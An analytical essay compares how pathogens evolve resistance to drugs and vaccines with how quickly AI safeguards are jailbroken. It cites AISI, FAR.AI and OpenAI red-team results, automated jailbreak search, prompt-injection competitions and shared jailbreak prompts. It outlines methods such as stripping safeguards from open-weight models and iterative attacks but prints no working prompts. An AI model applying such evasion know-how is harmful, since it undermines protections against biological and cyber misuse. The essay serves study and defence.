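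Hepatitis B is a better test of the role of targets. Vaccine protection depends almost entirely on a single site of nine amino acids, and several one-letter changes in the virus's genetic code can alter that site enough for the virus to escape. As expected, escape mutants appeared early, but they have not become dominant. In most recent surveys, their share in vaccinated populations is stable or falling, and one mutant that infected unvaccinated chimpanzees failed to infect vaccinated ones. Most of the mutants come from newborns of infected mothers and from liver transplant patients, in whom the virus was present before the vaccine had produced immunity. So even with a target that is easy to alter, resistance arose mostly where the vaccine did not act early, and it has not spread widely.

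Kennedy and Read developed their explanation knowing which vaccines pathogens had evolved to resist, so its fit with those cases is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. A stricter test would count how many of all the vaccines that have few targets or fail to block infection have remained effective.

### The arithmetic of two drugs

Combination therapy tries to give drugs the advantage that vaccines get from having many targets. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and one in 100 million is resistant to drug A. A doctor who prescribes A alone can expect 10 resistant cells to survive and multiply. If the same frequency holds for drug B, and the two kinds of mutation are independent, the expected number of cells resistant to both is

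$$10^9 \times 10^{-8} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-7}$$

When drugs A and B are given together, each kills the 10 cells that resist the other. Only a cell that resists both would survive, and there are on average 0.0000001 of these per patient, or about one among ten million patients.

The margin is smaller for tuberculosis. If roughly one cell in $10^5$ is resistant to each drug and a severe infection contains $10^{10}$ bacteria, the expected number of cells resistant to two drugs is 1, and about 63% of such patients would carry at least one. With a third drug, the expected number falls to 0.00001. Kerantzas and Jacobs use the same reasoning to explain why the first three-drug treatment for tuberculosis succeeded. They put the frequency of triple resistance at one in $10^{15}$, which is far too rare to expect among the bacteria in any patient.

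### The tuberculosis trials

Doctors tested the idea in tuberculosis before most other infections. The UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) first ran a trial of streptomycin alone, partly because postwar Britain could afford only a small supply of the drug. *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004) is an account by a doctor who ran the trial at one of the hospitals. The organisers randomly assigned 107 patients aged 15 to 30, all with rapidly advancing disease in both lungs, to streptomycin with bed rest (55 patients) or bed rest alone (52). Three specialists graded the monthly X-rays without knowing who had received the drug. The trial report, *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948), became a landmark partly because it explained how the organisers had kept doctors from knowing a patient's treatment in advance.

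In the first six months, four patients on streptomycin died, compared with 15 on bed rest alone. The advantage shrank over the next six months, when eight of the 51 survivors in the streptomycin group died and nine of the 37 in the bed-rest group. At six months, laboratories could still grow tuberculosis bacteria from the sputum of 47 of the 55 streptomycin patients. Crofton recalls patients who improved at first and then got worse as their bacteria became resistant, especially after the fourth month. The MRC had planned six months of daily treatment but stopped at four.

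Other early studies measured how resistance changed within individual patients. Pyle found that the share of resistant bacteria could rise from one in 88,750 to one in 367 after five weeks of streptomycin. Youmans and co-workers, cited by Sadusk and Swift in 1947, compared strains taken before and after treatment and found that seven of eight had become 500 to 1,000 times more resistant. According to Crofton, doctors had not seen resistance develop within individual patients during penicillin treatment.

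The MRC then tested a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). *Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin and Para-Amino-Salicylic Acid* (1950) reports the results. According to *Brain Tuberculosis*, a history of the disease, the trial randomly assigned patients to streptomycin, PAS or both. It kept the design of the first trial, so the results are comparable. The table uses Kerantzas and Jacobs's figures for the share of patients with streptomycin-resistant bacteria in this trial and in a follow-up on the dose of PAS.

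| Treatment | Time of measurement | Patients with streptomycin resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Streptomycin alone | After 120 days | 70% |
| Streptomycin with PAS | After 120 days | At most 9% |
| Streptomycin every three days, with PAS | After 120 days | 0% |
| Streptomycin with 5 g of PAS a day | After 5 months | 41% |
| Streptomycin with 20 g of PAS a day | After 5 months | 7% |

How well the combination prevents resistance depends heavily on the second drug's strength. PAS prevents resistance to streptomycin by killing or holding back the bacteria that streptomycin leaves alive. The 5 g dose treated the disease about as well as the 20 g dose but allowed almost six times as much resistance. A doctor who looked only at patients' health could have concluded that the smaller dose was adequate.

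The figures for streptomycin alone are somewhat uncertain. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that resistance developed in only 20% of the patients recruited to the first trial. That would be 11 people if the percentage refers to the streptomycin group, or about 21 if it refers to everyone recruited, and either number is well below 70% of those treated. The two trials may have differed in how many patients' bacteria the laboratories tested, or in how much growth despite the drug they counted as resistance. The contrast between 70% and 9% is more reliable because it comes from patients in the same trial.

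Doctors still needed combinations when a stronger drug became available. Isoniazid, the next major tuberculosis drug, was safe and effective, but 70% of patients who took it alone had resistant bacteria within three months. When doctors gave it with streptomycin and PAS for one to two years, relapse rates fell as low as 4% in some groups. Crofton's team in Edinburgh later reported curing all its patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. Crofton credits the trials, close study of resistance in individual patients and well-organised services, so drug combinations were only part of the reason.

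### Zidovudine alone and in combination

The effects of timing and number of targets are easier to separate with HIV, because doctors have given the same drug, zidovudine, at different times. When they gave this early HIV drug alone to people with established infections, resistance routinely followed. But when they gave it alone to healthcare workers who had just been exposed to the virus, for example through a needle injury, it cut the risk of infection about fivefold. Kennedy and Read consider this perhaps the clearest example of a drug that avoided resistance because people took it early. The drug had only one target in both cases, and the main difference was how much virus was present.

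The fivefold figure comes from a case-control study, not a randomised trial. The study compared workers who became infected with workers who did not, so it measured infections prevented rather than resistance. Preventing infection plausibly also prevents resistance, since a virus that never establishes itself in a person can't evolve there, but the study did not test this directly. Early use can also help a resistant strain spread if one is already circulating, because giving the drug to many healthy people removes the strain's susceptible competitors.

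People who already have HIV are treated with combinations of drugs, which attack more targets than a single drug does. This has improved their outcomes, largely by preventing resistance from evolving within the patient. Kennedy and Read note that resistance still arises rapidly in patients with HIV or hepatitis C who don't keep strictly to their treatment.

### When combinations fail

Multiplying the small frequencies of resistance to each drug gives a good estimate of the frequency of resistance to both only if the pathogen needs two separate changes and faces both drugs while it acquires those changes. Combinations fail when either condition does not hold.

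A single mutation may defeat both drugs. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one bacterium in ten billion has a mutation that blocks both A and B, perhaps by pumping both drugs out of the cell. Although this mutation is a hundred times rarer than resistance to either drug alone, a billion bacteria would contain 0.1 cells with it on average, a million times more than the estimate based on independent mutations. Almost all the risk of double resistance would then come from this one mutation. Vaccines can have the same problem. One type of pneumococcus escaped its vaccine by acquiring the outer coating of a type the vaccine didn't cover, which let it avoid antibodies against many sites at once. Layered AI safeguards have a similar problem when their failures are correlated, meaning that one layer tends to fail on the same cases as another.

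A patient's bacteria may resist one of the drugs before treatment starts. If most of them already resist drug A, combining A and B amounts to treatment with B alone, and the expected number of survivors in the example goes back to 10. When three-drug treatment for tuberculosis began, each drug faced existing resistance in roughly 1% to 3% of patients. The third drug helped these patients because it left them with two that still worked.

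Doctors may also add drugs one at a time, often because the first has stopped helping. Pyle's figures show how much this delay can increase the number of bacteria resistant to both drugs. Before treatment, one in 88,750 bacteria resisted streptomycin, or about 11,000 in an infection of a billion. If one in 100,000 of those also resists a second drug, the expected number resistant to both is about 0.1. After five weeks of streptomycin alone, one in 367 resisted it, which would mean 2.7 million streptomycin-resistant bacteria and about 27 resistant to both drugs. This assumes that the total number of bacteria stays the same. It often falls at first, but another early study found that the number of resistant bacteria rose even while the total was falling.

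Something similar can happen when a patient takes all the drugs together. If one drug stays in the body longer than the others, a patient who misses several doses has only that drug in their body for a while. In *Imperfect drug penetration leads to spatial monotherapy*, Moreno-Gamez, Hill and colleagues (2015) modelled the case where one drug acts alone in part of the body, rather than for a period of time. Their model divides the body into connected compartments. Two drugs reach most of the body, but one small region receives only one of them, and another, the sanctuary, receives neither. Treatment fails when a strain resistant to both drugs takes over the part that both drugs reach.

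Without the single-drug region, a pathogen has to acquire both mutations almost at the same time. Mutants with only one keep arising in the sanctuary, but the original strain grows faster there and drives them out. The single-drug region gives these mutants a place where they have the advantage. They can build up a lasting population, from which the second mutation eventually arises. In long treatment, this stepwise route becomes the more important one when

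$$\frac{N_{\text{single}}}{N_{\text{both}}} > \frac{\mu}{s}$$

The left side is the number of cells the pathogen could infect in the single-drug region, divided by the number in the region that both drugs reach. On the right side, $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $s$ is the fraction by which resistance reduces the pathogen's fitness. The HIV simulations used a mutation rate of $10^{-5}$ and a fitness reduction of 5%, which makes the threshold 0.0002, so a single-drug region one five-thousandth the size of the region both drugs reach would be enough.

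This result goes against the common medical advice to pair a drug that penetrates poorly with one that penetrates widely, so that at least one reaches every infected tissue. In the model, this pairing helps if it eliminates the sanctuary completely, because the pathogen then has nowhere to keep producing mutants. If some of the sanctuary remains, the wider coverage can speed up the evolution of resistance, which is fastest when the sanctuary and the single-drug region are about the same size. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues therefore recommend drugs that reach the same tissues when doctors can't eliminate the sanctuary, even though this may leave more of the pathogen alive in the short term.

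These results come from a model, and the evidence from patients is less clear. *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, a review, cites studies in which some tuberculosis lesions in effect received only one drug. But it also cites work by Dheda and colleagues, who studied patients whose bacteria already resisted several drugs and whose next treatment had failed, and found a single drug at an effective level in only a minority of lesions. Greater resistance was associated with low concentrations of several drugs at once, so poor penetration mattered in these patients, though mostly in a different way than in the model.

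*Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* compares two explanations for resistance during three-drug HIV treatment, missed doses and uneven drug penetration in the body. Models of both can produce mutations that appear one after another in a predictable order. Only the model of uneven penetration reproduced resistance that continues to emerge after years of treatment, and neither model accounts for all the data. Both problems occur in patients, but neither has been proven to be the usual reason the combination treatment fails.

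## How quickly are refusal training and classifiers evaded?

Measurements of AI safeguards go back only about three years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023, often in partnership with the companies that make them. By its December 2025 report, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

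The systems in this record may have differed in strength, because it counts both a system evaded in ten minutes and one evaded after a month as broken. Judging how quickly safeguards are evaded requires figures for the effort involved.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The fortyfold difference in expert hours mentioned earlier comes from two unnamed systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In both tests, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. Timing stopped once the system complied with a high share of the harmful requests. The older system took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known attack worked on it. The newer one took over seven hours, and the tester had to develop a new attack. AISI warns that compliance is an imperfect guide to risk, since an answer may be wrong or too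 difficult for a novice to use.

Some of the difference could be luck, because a tester may happen on a working attack early or late. A simple model suggests that luck doesn't explain most of it. If both systems were equally hard to break, and search times followed an exponential distribution, the chance that the newer system would take at least $r$ times as long as the older one would be

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

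Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which gives a chance of about 2%.

But a real difference between two systems does not establish a trend. AISI presents the pair as an example of progress, but another pair from the same period could have shown little or none. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems in its tests. AISI notes that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

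If the expert effort required had kept growing fortyfold every six months, a system released six months after the newer one would take about 280 hours to break, and one released a year after it about 11,000. In AISI's later tests, two OpenAI models took a matter of hours to break, although those tests concerned cyberattacks rather than biology.

### Differences between domains, developers and kinds of access

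Davies compared roughly how long his AISI team took to jailbreak models when one condition changed and the others stayed similar. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a thirtyfold difference. Among recent models from different developers, some took about five hours and others about 30 minutes, a tenfold difference. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model resists experts for hours, even if the same model can be jailbroken in minutes for a different kind of harm.

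Open-weight models are especially hard to protect. Anyone who downloads one can switch off its classifiers and remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't patch copies that have already been downloaded. AISI broke such models about as fast as it broke the less well defended closed systems. *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (The National, October 2026) reported that researchers at Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, found that people can strip the safety measures from leading models within three days. All 13 modified copies that the researchers tested failed.

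Some harmful requests work without a jailbreak. AISI found that even within a guarded domain, systems answered some malicious requests directly. Tech Against Terrorism asked 134 models 627 questions that would be useful to someone planning an attack. In 81 cases the model gave a complete answer, in another 51 it gave useful advice, and only two models provisionally passed. These counts seem to record whether a model ever gave such an answer, so a model that refused nearly every question could still fail. They measure gaps in coverage, not how long a working safeguard lasts against someone trying to get past it.

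### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's capabilities and safety tests. Two of OpenAI's 2026 system cards contain AISI results for cyberattacks.

AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert red-teaming. It obtained forbidden content on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied, and it also worked in agentic settings, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem.

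OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside red-teamers, and the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak they produced. That is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the attacks it knew about, but it doesn't show how long a new attack on the final configuration would have taken. The six hours were measured on a somewhat earlier version than the one the public received.

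The safeguards matter because GPT-5.5 has some ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a separate AISI test in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026 with more layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers that read the activations of the two larger models, and a two-stage monitor. The monitor's fast classifier flags conversations on sensitive topics, and a second model reasons about whether each flagged response breaks the rules. OpenAI estimates that the cyber safeguards on the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

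AISI tested this system over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards between rounds. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them, and the model appeared to keep its full ability while jailbroken. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones.

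The testers had much more information than an ordinary user. They could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would have to guess most of this from whether the system answered, and would probably need longer. AISI had similarly privileged access in earlier tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, when OpenAI switched off selected protections so that AISI could test the remaining ones separately. The hours are therefore best read as the time needed by an expert with inside knowledge. They can't be compared closely with the six hours for GPT-5.5 either, because OpenAI doesn't describe the access AISI had in that test. Still, a tenfold increase in blocked activity evidently did not increase the expert hours tenfold.

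OpenAI ran two other kinds of test on GPT-5.6. Four private red-teaming organisations tested it for more than a month with similar inside access, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip.

To measure whether the best attack from the automated search mattered in practice, OpenAI had the jailbroken model attempt tasks from CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, it solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10% at first and none after OpenAI added further protections. That final result applies only to this attack, and AISI's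 experts kept finding new ones.

### What FAR.AI's dollar figures measure

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, reports prices for evading AI safeguards. In July 2026, the group ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four leading models. The attacks covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, and an attack had to pass the 75% threshold in a domain to count as universal.

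Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. An attacker could find an attack that obtained harmful information in every domain for about $58, or in cyber alone for $24. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break. Some successful attacks used only components that a person could find in about fifteen minutes with a web search. The group found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

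The $58 is an estimate from successes, whereas the $14,000 is a lower bound from failures. A simplified calculation shows how such a bound works. Suppose a tester tries $N$ attacks at random, each costing $c$ dollars, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were $3/N$, a run of $N$ failures would happen only about 5% of the time. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that, and that an attacker would have to spend at least

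$$\text{cost} \geq \frac{cN}{3}$$

on average. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, puts the number of attacks at roughly 1,500. On this simple model, the bound would be the price of 500 attempts. If the group had tried 3,000 attacks and all had failed, the bound would have been twice as high, even though the safeguards were the same. The $14,000 thus partly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. The true cost could be $15,000 or several million.

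The bound also applies only to someone who searches with this toolkit. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. When an expert guided the search, the number of universal jailbreaks rose tenfold for some models. FAR.AI adds that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

AISI and FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 illustrate the limitation. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour and an attack takes ten hours, the attack costs $2,000, a seventh of FAR.AI's lower bound. AISI's inside access accounts for some of the difference, and an outside expert might need many times longer. OpenAI had also fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported by the time FAR.AI published. Still, the two results are compatible, because random search with a fixed toolkit can be expensive even if a skilled person who learns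 from each refusal gets through fairly cheaply.

The comparison between the four models is more reliable than the absolute figures because all four faced the same attacks. A better attacker who needed less than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably also need less than $58 for Grok 4.5.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test runs a prepared set of attacks and counts how many succeed. It takes few resources, is repeatable, and allows a fair comparison of many models. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports a test of this sort on 39 text models. Under attack, 35 of the models received a lower safety grade than they did on ordinary questions, and the average score fell by about 20 percentage points. A safety score from ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack.

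A fixed test becomes less useful as its attacks go out of date. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one such test, for which OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran the prompts on each tested model without any classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8% of the attacks in one biological category and 59.0% in the cyber category. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, withstood 97.3% and 91.5%.

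The improvement is probably real, but the test exaggerates its size because the prompts were written to defeat models like the older ones. OpenAI points this out and tried to make the test harder for Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra could not do well simply by having learned the patterns in that attacker's prompts.

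A model that scores high on a fixed test can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If the model withstands each attempt with probability $d$, and the attempts are independent, it withstands all of $n$ attempts with probability $d^n$. When $d$ is 91.5%, the chance of withstanding ten attempts is about 41%. When $d$ is 97.3%, it is about 76% for ten attempts and 6% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the next. An adaptive attacker also chooses each attempt based on the last refusal, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

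OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which the attacker can probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy during a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the $n$ attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on this test, and Astra did better than both, against attackers quite different from those in its training. This is stronger evidence for Astra than its fixed-test scores because the result depends less on how it handles old attacks. But the attackers still came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so the test can't show how Astra would do against an approach that nobody at OpenAI had thought of.

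Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attackers also defeated published academic defences with low reported attack success. FAR.AI's leaderboard is closer to a fixed test because it left out adaptive methods.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI also tested Astra with its full set of safeguards. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer enabled the model to produce working exploits on the ExploitBench benchmark. But automated searches found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this search used the equivalent of 200,000 A100 hours, excluding the attacking models' computing time, so the figure isn't comparable with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6.

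Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is the best result in the record for a full system under expert attack, but there are two reasons for caution.

The criteria for a jailbreak seem to have become stricter. In the GPT-5.6 tests, an attack passed the first screening if it produced forbidden output on several examples. At the same stage in the Astra tests, a cyber attack had to yield results on part of ExploitBench. The stricter test may well be a better measure of danger, but some attacks that would have counted in July might not have counted in September.

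OpenAI's account of the Astra tests also doesn't include a test of the safeguards by AISI, which broke GPT-5.6 in every round. The "no qualifying jailbreak" result for Astra therefore comes from different testers than the "often within hours" result for GPT-5.6.

A later AISI test does not show how quickly safeguards are evaded, because AISI ran it without the safeguards that usually stop a model from helping with attacks. In December 2026, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's most difficult simulated cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete it.

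Newer models are not always more resistant to jailbreaks. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, was less resistant than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by adjusting the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A chart of only the best result for each year would not show such setbacks.

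### Claims on social media

People often announce a jailbreak within hours of a model's release. If these claims were all correct and all meant the same thing, almost every system would be evaded in less than a day. Davies observes that breaking a model looks very easy on social media but sometimes very hard in company papers. Both impressions can be accurate, because a company may have tested its most heavily guarded domain while the person posting asked about something else.

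A screenshot doesn't show how many attempts failed before the successful one or whether the answer is correct. It may not show which model replied, either. When the GPT-5.6 safeguards block a request in ChatGPT, OpenAI offers users an easy way to retry it on a less capable model, so the answer may come from a model whose capabilities need less safeguarding.

Stronger evidence would include the exact model and confirmation that its normal safeguards were on. Somebody other than the claimant should choose the harmful requests, because the claimant could leave out failures. A small number of requests can be enough. If an attack really worked on only 75% of requests, it would have about a 4% chance of succeeding on 11 randomly chosen ones in a row, so eleven successes out of eleven would be reasonable evidence that it meets FAR.AI's threshold in that domain. Ten screenshots that the claimant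 selected would be almost no evidence, even if all of them were genuine.

The answers also need to be compared with those of the same model without safeguards, as in OpenAI's CyberGym comparison, because some jailbreaks make the model's answers too poor to be useful. Finally, someone else has to reproduce the result. An independent tester is preferable to the developer, who has a reason to set a high bar for accepting a jailbreak, although OpenAI did reproduce the ones AISI reported. A claim about speed also needs a record of the working time and of any known attack the claimant started from. The claimant can meet all these requirements without publishing the method.

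Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find. If they are right, then when someone claims a jailbreak but hasn't reported it privately, that is weak evidence that the claim is false.

### Which results concern one layer

Most of the results that report an attack's time and cost are for complete systems. The results for trained refusals alone come mainly from developers' own tests, because an outsider can't usually switch the classifiers off.

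| System | Tester | Domain | Result | What the tester attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed systems, 2024–2025 | AISI | Biology | 10 minutes and over 7 hours of expert time | Each system's safeguards as a whole |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Cyber | 6 hours of expert time | Full stack, before the final updates |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round | Full stack, with inside information |
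| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | All domains tested | About $58 | The safeguards in service |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | All domains tested | None found; estimated cost over $14,000 | The safeguards in service |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | Cyber, and possibly others | No qualifying jailbreak | Full stack, with some inside information |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Biology, high-risk category | Withstood 5.8% of fixed attacks | Trained refusals alone |
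| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Biology, high-risk category | Withstood 97.3% of fixed attacks | Trained refusals alone |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without its other layers, can't show how much the classifiers contributed, because the attacks were different. The model's trained refusals stopped hardly any of the attacks in OpenAI's fixed biological set, which other models had generated against earlier GPT models. FAR.AI, using its own attacks, could not find a universal jailbreak for the complete system. These results are consistent with the classifiers providing much of the protection. A fair comparison would test the same model against the same attacks with and without one layer, as Anthropic's classifier trials did.

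SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison, although it used direct requests rather than jailbreaks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched on. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had not behaved this way in the same kind of test. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

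Every version with the full production safeguards refused these requests, even before the fix. Testing only the finished product would therefore not have revealed that one of its layers was contributing almost nothing.

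## What sets the speed of evasion, and where does the comparison with drug resistance fail?

How long a safeguard lasts depends on how many people try to evade it as well as on how strong it is. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, and people make $n$ attempts a day. The chance that every attempt has failed after $t$ days is about $e^{-qnt}$. Setting this to one half gives the median time to the first success:

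$$t_{\text{median}} = \frac{\ln 2}{qn} \approx \frac{0.69}{qn}$$

If $q$ is one in a million, the median time to evasion is 69 days at 10,000 attempts a day and under 17 hours at a million attempts a day. The formula has the same form as the one for the chance that an infection contains a resistant mutant, with attempts in place of bacteria and $q$ in place of the mutation rate.

### How well the formula fits a crowd

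A public competition provides a rough check of the formula. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The attacks were prompt injections against AI agents, not chat jailbreaks. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, as the formula predicts when $q$ stays constant.

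The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, the median number of attempts to a first success would be about 140 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably need more, because the participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

Participants may have become more skilled even though the rates stayed steady. They could move on to another scenario after solving one, and the organisers counted identical attacks on the same model and scenario only once. Both could have hidden any improvement.

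An average $q$ also hides large differences between people. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Suppose experts make 100 of the 10,000 daily attempts, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and amateurs make the rest, each with a one in 10 million chance. The median time to a first success is then 63 days. Doubling the number of amateur attempts shortens it to 58 days, but doubling the number of expert attempts shortens it to 33 days. A count of users or queries is therefore a poor guide to how soon a safeguard will fail, unless it is broken down by skill.

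### Feedback and automated search

A person can learn from a refusal and try something better, but a failed mutation in one bacterium doesn't make later mutations in others more likely to succeed. Suppose that $q$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, starts at one in a million and rises by another one in a million after each day of 10,000 attempts. The median time to a first success is then about 11 days, compared with 69 days if $q$ stays constant.

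Automated search can use feedback on a much larger scale. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that needs no access to a system's internals. The researchers work at Anthropic and ran the method against the company's deployed classifiers. A single run produced 135 reusable inputs. When they tried these on 25 harmful biology requests, the classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of the resulting exchanges, depending on the model.

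Developers also run automated searches. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 search used 700,000 chip-hours, which 10,000 A100 chips could complete in about three days. Assuming, for illustration, that each attempt took one minute of chip time, the search would contain 42 million attempts, and a safeguard with a $q$ of one in a million would fail about 42 times. Money spent on computation can therefore replace a large crowd of attackers, a shortcut that pathogen populations lack.

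A developer's search for jailbreaks is like a laboratory's attempt to breed resistance to a drug before patients receive it. OpenAI continues its search after launch, so it competes with attackers to find the remaining jailbreaks. If both sides search in the same way and OpenAI makes nine attempts for every one by an attacker, it has a 90% chance of finding a given jailbreak first. Attackers who search differently could find jailbreaks first much more often.

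### How long shared jailbreaks circulate

The formula describes only the first success. Attackers can then share the jailbreak, which is the counterpart of a resistant strain's transmission between patients.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the early days of this process by collecting 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, posted by 803 accounts. Almost 79% of the accounts posted only one, but 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days.

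The researchers sorted the jailbreak prompts into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each small family over 42 days. In the 11 larger families, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days.

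Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts last longer because people share and adapt them. This is plausible, but part of the difference comes from how duration is measured. A family's duration runs from its earliest prompt to its latest, so a family of three prompts is likely to cover less time than one of forty. A prompt can also remain online long after it has stopped working.

More recent evidence suggests that shared jailbreaks now work less often. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 jailbreaks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested many rewordings of them on nine commercial models. About 2% of the tests succeeded, compared with an average of 68.5% on GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study. The size of the drop is very uncertain because the two teams chose and graded their tests differently, and the 2025 paper elsewhere gives success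 rates of 11% to 17% for the same collection.

It is also unclear how much shared jailbreaks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The people who wrote those jailbreaks weren't trying to evade this detector, so the drift resembles the constant change of the influenza virus more than resistance to a particular drug. An attacker who knew about the detector might have made it fail much sooner.

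*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) disputes the common view that jailbreaking is an escalating arms race. In real conversations with chat models, jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary messages, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. The models' replies also became less toxic over time. The paper concludes that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks get in practice, and that defences have improved faster than attacks.

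This conclusion fits the low success rate in the 2025 collection. It fits less well with Shen and colleagues' finding that shared jailbreak prompts were 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones and grew longer each month, although longer prompts are not necessarily more complex. More importantly, a limit on human ingenuity would not apply to an automated search. The paper that reached this conclusion warns that one complex attack from academic research could upset the balance and spread rapidly.

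### Reuse on other models

In medicine, cross-resistance occurs when a change that protects a pathogen from one drug also protects it from another. A jailbreak that works on several models is similar, because one discovery defeats several safeguards.

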